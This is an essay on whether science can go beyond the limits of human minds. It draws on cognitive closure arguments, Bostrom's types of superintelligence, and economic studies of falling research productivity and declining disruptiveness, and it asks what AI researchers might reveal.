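# Whether science can advance beyond the limits of the human mind

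## What it would mean for science to go beyond human minds

Nearly all existing science came from human minds, with the help of instruments and notations that people invented. Philosophers and scientists have long asked whether some of nature lies beyond what human minds can discover or follow, and they often start by considering animals. A dog can learn to sit and fetch, but no dog will ever grasp what a prime number is (a whole number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself). *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) uses this example to introduce the view that the human brain must be closed to some truths in the same way, which it goes on to criticise. The dog also doesn't know that it is missing anything. David Wolpert, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, suspects in an essay excerpted by the institute (2022) that his dog cannot imagine that its food tin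 is made of processed rock, or that machines built from similar rock draw the white lines in the sky. He asks whether the dog could ever know that such ideas exist. The same question can be asked about people and some truths of nature.

Animals may well react to numbers without having concepts of them. The review *Are prime numbers special?* (2022) even covers experiments on primes with newly hatched chicks. But the dog has no concept of a prime, so it can't ask questions about primes, such as whether they ever run out. People, unlike the dog, can at least wonder what they are missing. The dog illustrates how a mind could be shut out of a truth, which philosophers call cognitive closure, but it doesn't show that human minds are in that condition.

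The modern dispute goes back to 1872, when the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond told a congress of German scientists and physicians that two questions would never be answered: what matter and force are, and how consciousness arises from matter. Scientists were used to saying *ignoramus*, "we do not know", about problems they hoped to solve later. In *Ignoramos et ignorabimus*, du Bois-Reymond said *ignorabimus*, "we will not know", about these two. In the title essay of *Possible Worlds* (1927), the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined how things would look to a philosophical dog, bee and barnacle, and ended with a suspicion that the universe may be not just queerer than anyone so far has supposed, but "queerer than we can suppose". David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of the day, rejected the "foolish ignorabimus" in a speech to du Bois-Reymond's old audience, the same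 society, in Königsberg in September 1930, and closed with "We must know, we will know." Hilbert had held since 1900 that every definite problem in mathematics ends either in an answer or in a proof that no solution is possible on the terms given. Smith's *David Hilbert's Radio Address* recounts that one day earlier, at another conference in the same city, the young logician Kurt Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem, which undercut Hilbert's own programme for mathematics.

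### Three kinds of limit

Du Bois-Reymond and Haldane were worried about different things. To see how, it helps to sort limits by whom they bind.

An *absolute limit* comes from logic or physics and applies to every possible inquirer. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (Hossenfelder, 2010) uses the standard example that nothing with mass can travel faster than light. If a star is ten light years away, no civilisation, however clever, can send a probe there and receive its report in less than twenty years.

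A *species limit* is one that human minds have because of how they are built, but that another kind of mind might exceed. For example, people can hold only about seven items in working memory at once. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) calls this restriction striking because simple computers easily exceed it.

A *practical limit* is a limit of time, money, numbers or organisation, and more effort could push it back. Hossenfelder's extreme example is a particle collider the size of the Milky Way, roughly what physicists would need to study collisions at the energies where they expect gravity to show quantum effects.

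Some limits are hard to classify as either practical or absolute. Hossenfelder also cites a calculation that a detector as big as Jupiter, running for the lifetime of the universe, would not detect a single graviton (the particle thought to carry gravity). She calls this a practical impossibility. But any improvement to the detector would make it collapse into a black hole, and more money wouldn't prevent that, so if the physics is right, this looks more like an absolute limit on that kind of detector. A practical limit can also become permanent. Hossenfelder points out that a society may need to solve some problem to keep doing research at all, so if it makes progress too slowly, it may never solve that problem.

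Species limits are also hard to pin down because people find ways around them. Nobody can see ultraviolet light or hear ultrasound, yet scientists study both with instruments that convert them into something people can perceive. Pencil and paper similarly extend working memory. Boudry and colleagues therefore distinguish the limits of a bare brain from those of a brain with scaffolding, meaning the tools, notations, computers and institutions that extend what it can do. Working memory's limit of seven items applies to the bare brain and is not very worrying. The species limits that matter for the future of science are any that people could never overcome with scaffolding.

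A species can be limited by how its mind is organised, even if it has plenty of brainpower. Haldane's imaginary dog has a brain as well organised as a human one, but organised differently, with smell as the most real property of things. He still doubts that it would arrive at the human idea of a *thing*, a neutral object that is the same for everybody, because so many smells carry an emotion for a dog. Presumably people could likewise miss ideas that a differently organised mind would find easy.

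Du Bois-Reymond claimed an absolute limit. The French mathematician Laplace had imagined a mind that knows the position and motion of every atom and can calculate the whole past and future from them, and Du Bois-Reymond argued that even this mind could not explain consciousness. Haldane's suspicion is about a species limit, because it concerns what "we" can suppose. The physicist Max Planck described a practical limit when he wrote, in a passage that Boudry and colleagues quote, that every advance makes the next task harder and requires more from researchers.

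A scientific field can stall for different reasons, but its researchers would see the same thing in each case, years of work without progress. Hossenfelder thought fundamental physics had stalled when she wrote of several decades without a breakthrough. If it has, there may be nothing more to find, or nothing that any experiment could reach. Or a better theory may exist that no human has the concepts to think of. It is also possible that humans could think of the theory, but the experiment that would point to it costs too much.

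Hossenfelder goes further and argues that nobody can ever establish that a barrier is fundamental. Even a mathematical proof of impossibility applies only to mathematical objects, and evidence can support but never verify the claim that those objects match the world. Her example is the Coleman-Mandula theorem, which restricts the symmetries that a theory of particles can have. Physicists found a loophole in its assumptions, and the large field of supersymmetry grew out of it. Her argument rules out certainty but not strong evidence, and the evidence that nothing travels faster than light is about as strong as any in physics. A stall in progress by itself is far weaker evidence, because it fits all the explanations above. The most direct way to tell whether a limit is specific to the human species would be to have a different kind of mind work on the problem and see whether it gets further.

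### Four things that science yields

What counts as going beyond human minds also depends on what one wants from science. *Prediction* is saying in advance what will happen, and *control* is making it happen or preventing it. An *explanation* is an account of why it happens. *Understanding* is a person's grasp of that account, so an explanation can exist in writing without anyone understanding it.

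Prediction, control and explanation usually come together, but it is possible to have the first two without the third. A doctor may know that a drug relieves pain, for how long and at what dose, and give it with confidence, even though nobody knows how it works.

Du Bois-Reymond gave an extreme example of this. He imagined a being that puts together all the atoms of Julius Caesar as he stood at the Rubicon, each in its place and with its proper velocity. The new Caesar would have the old one's memories and ambitions. The being could make as many Caesars as it liked and, given the perfect knowledge supposed earlier, calculate every movement in their brains. Yet he thought it still could not understand how the atoms it had arranged came to feel anything. His main argument is that he finds the connection inconceivable, but people have found many true things inconceivable. Even if he was wrong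 about consciousness, the example illustrates unlimited prediction and control without explanation.

Quantum mechanics is the real case closest to this. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, but they do not even try to agree on a true picture of a quantum state, as Boudry and colleagues describe. The usual method represents the state as a wave function. Another uses a function that resembles a probability distribution but can take negative values, and it gives the same predictions. Physicists do understand the theory to some degree, though much less well than they can predict with it. Boudry and colleagues note that experienced physicists develop a feel for the subject and can often tell that a result is wrong before they can say why. Richard Feynman, who knew the theory as well as anyone, thought it safe to say that nobody understood it, which is probably too strong.

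So a claim that science will end, or that machines will take it beyond human minds, is incomplete without saying which of the four is meant, because prediction, for example, could keep improving long after understanding had stopped.

### New laws and new findings about complex things

What is left to discover is also ambiguous. Some discoveries are fundamental laws, such as the equations for a new force. Others are findings about complicated things that obey known laws, such as how a particular protein folds or why an economy goes into recession. Much of science is of the second kind, and knowing the laws isn't enough to make these discoveries, just as knowing the rules of chess isn't enough to play well.

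Hossenfelder writes that most particle physicists believe the properties of atoms and molecules, and how chemical reactions proceed, follow in principle from the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces. Scientists are a long way from deriving them in practice, and further still from deriving biology or psychology. She also cites a proof that the large-scale properties of one kind of system cannot be derived from its basic ones, even in theory. That kind of system is infinitely large, so nothing in the world quite matches it, and how far the result applies to finite systems remains an open question.

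The list of fundamental laws could turn out to be short and nearly complete, while the study of what those laws allow goes on more or less indefinitely. The obstacles probably differ too. Finding a new law of physics may require a new and very expensive instrument, which even a cleverer physicist would have to wait for. With a complex system, we may already have the basic rules and much of the data but lack someone who can work out what follows from them. I expect a better mind to make more difference there.

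### Superintelligence

Much of the current interest in these questions comes from the prospect of a better mind. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity. It could be a computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue. The scientific community can do things that no individual could, but it does not qualify because it isn't a single intellect and it does many things worse than one person, such as holding a conversation.

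In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, distinguished three forms. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises the chapter.

- A **speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, only much faster. At a thousand times human speed it could do a millennium of theoretical work in a year, but a chemical reaction that takes a day would feel to it like a wait of almost three years.
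- A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds working together. It would do best on research that divides into parts, such as testing a great many candidate drugs or materials at once.
- A **quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do work that other animals cannot. In research it might come up with concepts that no human team would have hit on.

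Today's scientific community is a collective of many minds, but it does not meet the definition in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *collective superintelligence*. That definition requires a group to vastly outperform any *current* cognitive system across many very general domains, and today's scientific community is itself a current cognitive system.

Speed and numbers mainly push back practical limits. Only quality directly affects a species limit, and none of the three affects an absolute one. Bostrom adds that each form could eventually produce the others, so they could all end up able to do the same tasks. This is plausible, but it assumes that a large number of fast, human-level minds could design a mind better than their own. More speed would not help them if designing such a mind is beyond human-level thinking.

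### Two senses of superhuman science

"Superhuman science" can mean research whose results no unaided human could have reached, or research whose results no human can follow. People tend to confuse the two, but neither implies the other.

Climate science is superhuman in its reach. Boudry and colleagues observe that no scientist could model the planet's climate without computers. Yet people understand how global warming works. The same may hold for results that come from AI, since mathematicians' failure to find a proof does not show that they could not learn to follow one.

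In the opposite case, scientists develop a theory entirely by themselves, but what it describes is beyond their grasp. Haldane's imaginary barnacles illustrate this. A barnacle is fixed to its rock and feels only what its arms can reach. It sees anything farther away as a flat "vision" and has little idea of distance. The most advanced barnacles compare the directions in which they each see a vision and use them to calculate an extra number. When the number falls to zero, something real appears within reach. The barnacles have discovered the third dimension, and their mathematics is sound, but they cannot imagine a three-dimensional world and none of them takes the idea seriously. Quantum mechanics may have put physicists in a milder version of the same position.

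Taken literally, the word "unaided" in the first sense makes much of ordinary science superhuman already, since hardly anyone now discovers anything without instruments and computers. A stricter test would count only what people could not discover even with every tool they might build. But an AI system is also a tool that people build, so one could credit its discoveries to humans, just as we credit the discovery of moons to astronomers rather than telescopes. That is reasonable as long as people can interpret what the tool shows them. If an AI system chose the question, found the answer and checked it, and no person could follow any of those steps, it would be odd to call the result a human discovery.

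## Whether the slowing of science means discoveries are running out

One explanation for a slowdown in science is that nature has little left to reveal. The idea is old. Luminet (2008), in *Is Science Nearing Its Limits?*, quotes the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who said in the early nineteenth century that nobody could repeat what Newton did, because there is only one universe to explain. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent extended the thought to science in general in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), and the science journalist John Horgan made it famous with *The End of Science* (1996). Their argument runs roughly like this:

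1. Nature has a limited number of deep laws and structures.
2. Scientists can discover each of them only once.
3. They tend to find the biggest and most accessible ones first.
4. They have already found most of those, and got them right.

If all four are true, the discoveries still to come will be smaller or harder to reach, and great ones will eventually stop.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise. The first is plausible for fundamental laws but much less so for findings about the complicated things that obey them. Horgan accepts this. He expects scientists to keep filling in details and finding applications, and claims only that they will make no more discoveries on the scale of evolution or quantum mechanics. The third premise needs qualifying, because what is accessible depends on the instruments available. Jupiter's moons were out of reach until the telescope was invented, and then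 they were easy to find.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Lagrange's own example does not satisfy it, because there was a second system of the world to find. Einstein's general relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity about a century after Lagrange's death.

Stent gave different reasons why different fields would end. Anatomy and geography each have a bounded subject, so they end once people have described all of it. He thought physics had no such boundary, but that physicists would run into rising costs and the limits of human understanding. Only fields like anatomy and geography would end because nothing was left to discover.

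### The mistake of 1900

The standard reply to Horgan is that physicists believed the same thing around 1900 and were badly wrong. Lord Kelvin lectured on two "clouds" over the physics of his time, the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether and the unexplained radiation of hot bodies. According to Luminet, Kelvin expected classical physics to explain both soon, but work on these problems led to relativity and quantum mechanics. In 1980, Stephen Hawking similarly suggested that theoretical physicists might reach their goal by the end of the century.

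Horgan answers that the story is partly a myth, because few physicists in 1900 really thought their subject was finished. He also objects to the inference. Science has moved fast for only a few centuries, which is too short a time to show that fast progress is permanent. It could be a passing episode, as the exploration of the Earth was. The claim that Europeans had found every continent was wrong in 1600, when they had not yet found Australia or Antarctica, but it was right by 1900.

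This answer is right that a run of false alarms doesn't prove the next one false, but it doesn't support the fourth premise. Kelvin's case suggests how hard that premise is to judge. He knew about both problems that would overturn classical physics but misjudged how much solving them would change. Physicists have unsolved problems now too, and nobody can tell in advance how important they will turn out to be.

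Luminet notes that earlier announcements of the end of science came after triumphs, when it seemed that nobody could do better, whereas people now infer the end from disappointing progress. Economists and sociologists have tried to measure the slowdown.

### Falling research productivity

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), who calculated research productivity, the rate of progress divided by the research effort that produces it. For most areas, they measured effort as research spending divided by the pay of highly educated workers, which is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. For diseases, they counted publications or clinical trials instead.

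For the whole economy, progress meant growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't account for. For chips it meant growth in the number of transistors, for crops growth in yield per acre, for drugs the number of new approvals, and for diseases the years of life saved.

| Area (United States, except chips) | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
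|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1930s to 2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |
| Computer chips | 1971 to 2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn (seed research) | 1969 to 2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Cotton (seed research) | 1969 to 2009 | up 11-fold | down 4-fold |
| New drugs | 1970 to 2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| Breast cancer (clinical trials) | 1975 to 2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold |
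| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968 to 2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |

Progress itself held up fairly well in most of these areas. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, but it took 18 times as many researchers to keep that up. Growth in the whole economy fell by a factor of less than two, and the rise in research effort accounts for the rest of the 41-fold drop in research productivity. Research productivity rose in only about 12% of the 469 public companies that Bloom and colleagues could follow across three decades.

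Research productivity has risen in some fields and periods. For cancer, it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling, and for drugs it partly recovered after 2007. For cotton, it rose slightly if one also counts research on pesticides and other crop protection. But the general decline is hard to dismiss, since it appears in industries with little in common.

### What the formula implies

Bloom and colleagues describe the pattern with a simple formula. Leaving out a constant, it is

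growth rate of A = research effort × A⁻ᵇ

where A is the level of technology and b measures how quickly progress gets harder as A rises. If b is zero, a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth forever. If b is 3, then each time A doubles, the same effort produces only one-eighth of the growth, because 2³ is 8. Keeping growth steady therefore takes eight times the effort for each doubling.

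Suppose technology improves by 1.5% a year, so that it doubles in about 46 years. If b is 3, research effort has to grow eightfold in that time, or about 4.5% a year. American research effort has grown at close to that rate, about 4.3% a year since the 1930s. Bloom and colleagues estimate that b is 3.4 for the whole economy.

If effort stops growing, technology still doubles, but it takes about 156 years instead of 46, and by then growth has fallen to 0.19% a year. Growth never stops completely, because the formula has no ceiling. However large A becomes, further research still produces some improvement. Even taken at face value, then, these measurements show that progress takes increasing effort, which is a weaker claim than Horgan's.

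Chips have a b of only 0.2, the lowest of any area with a clear decline, so each doubling of the transistor count takes just 15% more research effort than the last. Research productivity still fell 18-fold because there were more than twenty doublings. Companies paid for all that research because demand for better chips kept growing. Productivity here is also measured by percentage gains. Because the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over the period, each researcher in 2014 was adding far more transistors than one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues write that a more accurate title for their paper would be about whether *exponential growth* is getting harder to achieve.

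### Whether the shortage is of ideas or of growth

These measurements also use economic growth as a proxy for ideas, but the two don't always change together. The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares research to the fuel in a car. A car that burns more fuel without picking up speed may have an engine that is wearing out, or it may be going uphill.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separated the two steps by counting patents. From 1977 to 2017, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose across all American firms but fell among publicly traded firms, which much earlier work relied on. In the late 1970s a firm that raised its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8% more. Productivity also grew faster at firms whose patents grew faster,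 and this link did not weaken. The decline was in the growth that patents do not account for.

Because firms can patent trivial ideas, Fort and colleagues also counted citations and "breakthrough" patents, which rose relative to spending too. They acknowledge that unpatented ideas could still be getting scarcer. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) offers a possible reason why firms could find more ideas without growing faster. In American manufacturing, the return on extra research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but innovations seem to have become obsolete faster as rivals overtook them.

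The economic evidence is about technology, so it doesn't bear directly on Horgan's kind of discovery. Laws of nature aren't patented, and general relativity did little for productivity in 1915. The conclusion that useful ideas are running out also looks considerably less secure than it did a few years ago.

### The burden of knowledge

Discoveries could become harder for people to make even if plenty remained to be found. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that each generation has to learn more before it can add anything, which he called the burden of knowledge. Bloom and colleagues cite his two main findings, that inventors are older when they first patent and that research teams have grown. People can cope with a growing literature by studying longer or specialising and working in teams, and they seem to do both. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* mentions similar evidence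 from academic science, where people publish their first solo paper later in life.

The burden doesn't have to grow with every discovery. A good theory can replace many separate facts, and a student today learns Newton's mechanics far faster than Newton worked it out. But if reaching the frontier keeps taking longer, it leaves less time for research in a working life of perhaps forty years. This would be partly a limit of the human species, because it depends on how fast people learn and how long they live.

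### Less able researchers on average

A larger research workforce may also be less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. The share of the workforce in research roughly tripled over that time, mostly because many more people went to college. If the most able people were already going to college in 1960, the expansion brought in people who were less able on average.

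Nobody measured researchers' ability directly over those decades, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from pay. Earnings among researchers became more spread out as their numbers rose, as expected if weaker researchers were joining strong ones. People who left research also earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people who are only just in the profession are less able than its average member. The 49% depends on their model, and pay is an imperfect guide to scientific talent. But they also cite more direct evidence from Denmark, where the average IQ of new PhD students fell substantially after a 2002 policy expanded enrolment.

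Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell by a factor of eight between the 1960s and the 2000s. A halving of researchers' ability would account for a factor of about two, with a factor of four left to explain. Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for talent by weighting researchers by their pay, but they acknowledge that the average graduate, whose pay they used as the yardstick, may have become less able too.

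The loss of ability is temporary, because it stops once the research share of the workforce stops rising. Ekerdt and Wu find that separating this effect from permanent diminishing returns raises predicted long-run growth by a factor of 1.85. Applying the same correction to the estimate of 3.4 for b would lower it to about 1.8, and each doubling of technology would then take about three and a half times the effort rather than ten times.

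Ability is hard to separate from the burden of knowledge. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu report that inventors who first patented in the 2010s received roughly 43% fewer citations than the 1980s cohort, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Newcomers may be less able, but Ekerdt and Wu concede that the gap could also exist, at least partly, because newcomers now take longer to get up to speed.

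### Less disruptive papers

Researchers have also looked for a slowdown in how scientists cite each other. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive over several decades. Their data covered almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents.

Their measure, the CD index, assumes that a disruptive paper makes earlier work unnecessary, so later papers cite it without citing its references. The calculation covers every paper from the next five years that cites the original paper, its references or both. The index is the number that cite the original but none of its references, minus the number that cite both, divided by the total. If six of ten later papers cite only the original, two cite both and two cite only its references, the index is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. It runs from −1 for a paper that purely builds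 on earlier work to 1 for a paper that completely displaces it.

This method has a weakness when a database is missing a paper's references. Later papers can't be counted as citing those references, so the paper scores a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 from the published charts, though not from the analysis. In a similar database, 97% of the papers with that score had no recorded references. When they left out the perfect scores, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also looked up 100 of the papers with no recorded references and found that 93 did have references. They argue that the measured decline mostly reflects better record-keeping.

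Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that much of the problem came from the critics' own database. About a fifth of the items they could check were editorials, book reviews and other material that isn't research. When they dropped every item without references from that database, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. In their own data, adjusted for missing references as Holst and colleagues had proposed, the fall was nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also count nearly a hundred other studies that find a decline, some of which do not use citations.

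So missing references probably exaggerated the original curve, but a real decline seems to remain. Its meaning is less clear. Average disruptiveness can fall because there are more ordinary papers, and the 2023 study found that the number of highly disruptive papers each year had stayed about the same. Park and colleagues also point to studies in which disruptiveness rises in young or fast-changing fields, such as AI and fetal surgery. This suggests that individual fields mature, which doesn't mean that science as a whole is running out of discoveries.

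Progress may also slow because a field publishes too much. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans found that when a field publishes very many papers a year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already famous, and the list of most-cited work hardly changes. They argue that readers overwhelmed by new papers fall back on the ones everybody knows, so promising ideas can't get enough attention. Large fields also tend to be mature, so the finding doesn't rule out that discoveries are running out. But if Chu and Evans are right, a field could stall while important published discoveries go unnoticed, and hiring more researchers could make the problem worse.

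### One curve and three causes

Rising research effort and falling returns could have more than one cause. There may be fewer things left to discover, the remaining discoveries may be beyond human reach, or the trouble may lie in how societies organise research and choose researchers. All three could be true at once. Several findings above concern organisation and selection, such as the drop in average ability and the crowding of large fields. Bloom and colleagues mention two more possibilities, that companies do research mainly to defend their market position and that basic research has been cut.

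It may not matter much which cause is the main one if all researchers are human, but it matters a great deal if the new researchers are not.

If discoveries are running out, machines would face the same diminishing returns as people. With b at 3, an eightfold increase in research effort would at first raise growth from 1.5% to 12% a year. Technology would double in about 19 years, by which time growth would have fallen back to 1.5%. A cleverer researcher might choose experiments better, but that would not increase the number of discoveries left to make.

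If science is slowing because of human limits, a value of b estimated from human researchers is weak evidence about machines. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that AI removes the burden of knowledge, because an AI system can take in a whole literature quickly and does not need decades of training. If so, AI should produce a burst of discoveries from existing evidence, especially in fields where training takes longest or answers draw on several specialities.

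If science has slowed because adding more scientists lowers their average ability, machines would avoid the problem, since copies of an AI system are all equally able. But if crowded journals are holding a field back, millions of machine-written papers would crowd them further. In that case, human scientists could also speed up without machines by changing how they fund and publish research.

The cost of physical testing could make a field look depleted even if it had many discoveries left to make. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has doubled roughly every nine years, partly because trials are expensive and partly because a new drug has to improve on all the existing ones. AI researchers would face these costs too.

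### Which evidence could tell the causes apart

Figures for total research spending and economic growth can't separate the causes of the slowdown, and more decades of the same figures wouldn't help. Fort and colleagues point out that economists can always make the formula match the record by choosing a different b for each period and industry. The estimate of b therefore reflects the combined effect of every cause. The disruption index has the same problem, since it would fall if fields were exhausted, if researchers had become too specialised or if authors cited more old papers.

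Data on researchers themselves are more useful. The age at which people first patent is evidence about the burden of knowledge, and the Danish enrolment figures are evidence about selection. If a reform of funding or publishing restored research productivity in one field while similar fields kept slowing, that would be good evidence for an institutional cause. These data can establish that a particular cause exists, but not how much is left to discover once that cause is gone.

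One way to test whether discoveries are running out is to have a different kind of mind work on the same problems. The test would be most informative if that mind had only the evidence and instruments that people already had. If it then made major discoveries in a field, that field had not been exhausted, even if research productivity had been falling. AI systems have begun to produce results of this kind, mostly in mathematics, where researchers don't have to wait for experiments. Such a success would not by itself prove that people were incapable of the discovery, because they might have made it with more time or better organisation.

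Failure would be much harder to interpret. Horgan (2026), in *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, still suspects that reality is insoluble, and guesses that even a godlike computer would get stuck on why anything exists at all. If a machine got stuck there, the question might have no answer, or the machine might not be good enough. Even if Horgan is right about that question, we could infer little from that about whether biology or physics is nearly complete.

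Researchers could learn more by measuring b for the machines directly. They could set ten, a hundred and then a thousand copies of one AI system to work on the same field and record how the returns change as discoveries accumulate. Every copy would have the same ability and training, so neither selection nor a lengthening education could explain a decline. Many copies of one system would probably try the same ideas, though, so the experimenters would have to subtract the effect of that duplication before attributing the rest of the decline to discoveries getting harder to find.

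## The argument that some truths are closed to human minds

A field can also stall while major discoveries remain, if human minds are unable to make them. The usual case for such a limit starts from biology:

1. Human brains are evolved organs. Natural selection shaped them to help people survive and have children, and the ability to do science came as a by-product.
2. Every other species is closed to some truths, as dogs are to truths about prime numbers.
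3. Nothing about people exempts them from gaps of the same kind.
4. So some truths are probably closed to human minds.

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the standard definition of cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. The property may still be real and natural. Electrons, for example, exist even though no monkey can think about them.

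Closure has to come from the mind itself, and no amount of extra time or money would remove it. Many kinds of permanent ignorance therefore don't count. Wolpert gives the example of the number of cells in Bob, a dinosaur that lived 90 million years ago where Wolpert's house now stands. Nobody will ever know the number, but everybody understands what it would mean to know it. We also can't observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, but Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that an alien with a better brain couldn't either.

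### Minds with a fixed structure

The linguist Noam Chomsky bases his case on how children learn language rather than on a comparison of species. Children learn their first language from patchy evidence, and he attributes this to an innate faculty suited to languages of a certain type. The same faculty makes other possible languages unlearnable, at least in the way a child learns. Chomsky thinks people also have a "science-forming faculty", which lets them find some theories but keeps them from finding others. He therefore separates *problems*, which people could in principle solve, from *mysteries*, which they can't because of how their minds are built. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, gives heredity as an example of a problem. Nobody knew its mechanism before the discovery of DNA's structure, but people were able to find it.

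Chomsky (2020) argues that the properties that give the mind its enormous scope should also limit the questions people can formulate and their ability to answer them. He doesn't claim to know where the limits are, and thinks scientists should push against them and look for them by experiment.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Anything that thinks must have some internal structure, and that structure restricts which thoughts it can have, so there are bound to be thoughts that people can't think. The argument would apply to any mind, including a superintelligence. But a differently built mind would presumably have different gaps, so it could still discover things that people can't.

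Vlerick accepts that a mind's structure limits how it can represent the world, but denies that any part of the world must therefore be out of its reach. He imagines a creature that specifies a location by two coordinates, and another that divides space into frames, then smaller frames, and so on. The second creature may be unable to think in coordinates, but it can pick out the same point just as precisely. Similarly, a bat and a frog can both locate a fly, the bat by echo and the frog by sight.

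This is a good reply to the claim, which Chomsky has called a truism, that closure simply follows from having a structured mind. But it doesn't establish that people have a substitute for every representation they lack, since the bat and the frog can both find the fly and still never work out what it is made of.

### What evolution makes likely

Wolpert adds that high intelligence has been very rare in the history of life. He thinks this is probably because intelligence usually does an animal more harm than good. He doubts that evolution needs a billion years to design a brain like ours, because other complicated abilities, such as vision and defence against microbes, are common. Gram for gram, the brain uses far more energy than any organ except the heart and liver. Selection should therefore have given early humans only the minimum intelligence they needed to live as social omnivores in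 African forest and savanna. If a complete science requires some mental ability that neither helped them survive nor was a side effect of one that did, people don't have it.

General relativity was no use on the savanna, yet people can do it, so at least some of the abilities science needs arose as side effects of others. Wolpert himself calls the distance between what early humans needed and what Einstein could do a "chasm" that needs explaining. Whatever the explanation, usefulness to our ancestors is evidently a poor guide to which subjects people can master.

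Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from evolution. Boudry and colleagues quote Nicholas Rescher, who holds that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be an intelligible one. On this view, brains that use so much energy would never have evolved if they hadn't made sense of the world. But a large brain could help its owner survive by tracking game and recognizing poisonous berries, even if atoms were unintelligible. Evolution gives good reason to expect that the unaided brain has limits, but very little evidence about whether science will reach them.

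### The comparison with other animals

Wolpert also turns the comparison with animals into a rough calculation. Billions of other species have lived on Earth, and he thinks we can be sure that none of them could fully understand physical reality, because human science already contains things their members could never understand. That leaves only our own species in doubt. He suggests applying Laplace's law of succession. Under this law, if the first n cases all came out the same way, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten species that couldn't fully understand reality, the probability that the eleventh couldn't either would be 11/12, or about 92%. After a billion, the chance that the next species could would be about one in a billion.

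Wolpert admits that this calculation is crude. The law treats the next case as if we knew nothing else about it. The same calculation would put the chance that humans can do algebra at about one in a billion, since no other species can. People differ from other animals in the very abilities at issue, so we learn little by counting the other animals.

His second statistical argument is based on the range of mental abilities among all living things, which has never shrunk except in mass extinctions and has often grown. If it keeps growing, some future organisms will have abilities that no species has today. This is plausible, but a new ability need not reveal new truths. Echolocation was once new, and scientists have worked out how it functions without having it themselves.

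Wolpert gives the example of the paramecium, a single-celled organism that can't answer questions about physical reality or even conceive of a question. To people, questions and answers seem indispensable for understanding anything. Wolpert asks whether a full understanding of reality might require something equally basic that no human can imagine. People would not notice that it was missing, and nobody could give an example of it. The paramecium therefore helps explain the idea of such a gap but provides little evidence that people have one.

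The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel think the comparison with animals fails because animals cannot pose the questions they fail to answer, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioglu, 2016) quotes both. Dennett imagines a library of all possible books, one of which must be the best account of consciousness in under five hundred pages of short English sentences. He asks why people couldn't understand that book if they can understand every sentence in it. Kriegel makes the stronger claim that understanding a question necessarily involves understanding its possible answers.

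Fermat's last theorem is a difficulty for both of them. It states that no cube is the sum of two cubes, no fourth power is the sum of two fourth powers, and so on for all higher powers of positive whole numbers. A schoolchild can understand the question of whether this is true and knows that the answer is yes or no. But the proof, which Andrew Wiles completed in 1994, depends on ideas developed only in the twentieth century. Most people who can read every sentence of a book containing the proof would still not follow it. So people can ask a question without having the concepts that explain the answer. In this case people did eventually acquire the concepts, which gives Dennett some support.

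Demircioglu defends the comparison differently, by separating two kinds of closure. Closure is linguistic if a mind would have to understand questions about a property to have access to it, and non-linguistic if it would not. Closure to colour may be non-linguistic. A monkey can pick out ripe fruit by its colour without asking any questions, and an animal that lacks colour vision is missing something that language alone wouldn't supply. If animals have gaps of this kind, the ability to ask questions doesn't protect humans from having them too. Demircioglu adds that even if people could answer every question they can formulate, there might be others they can't.

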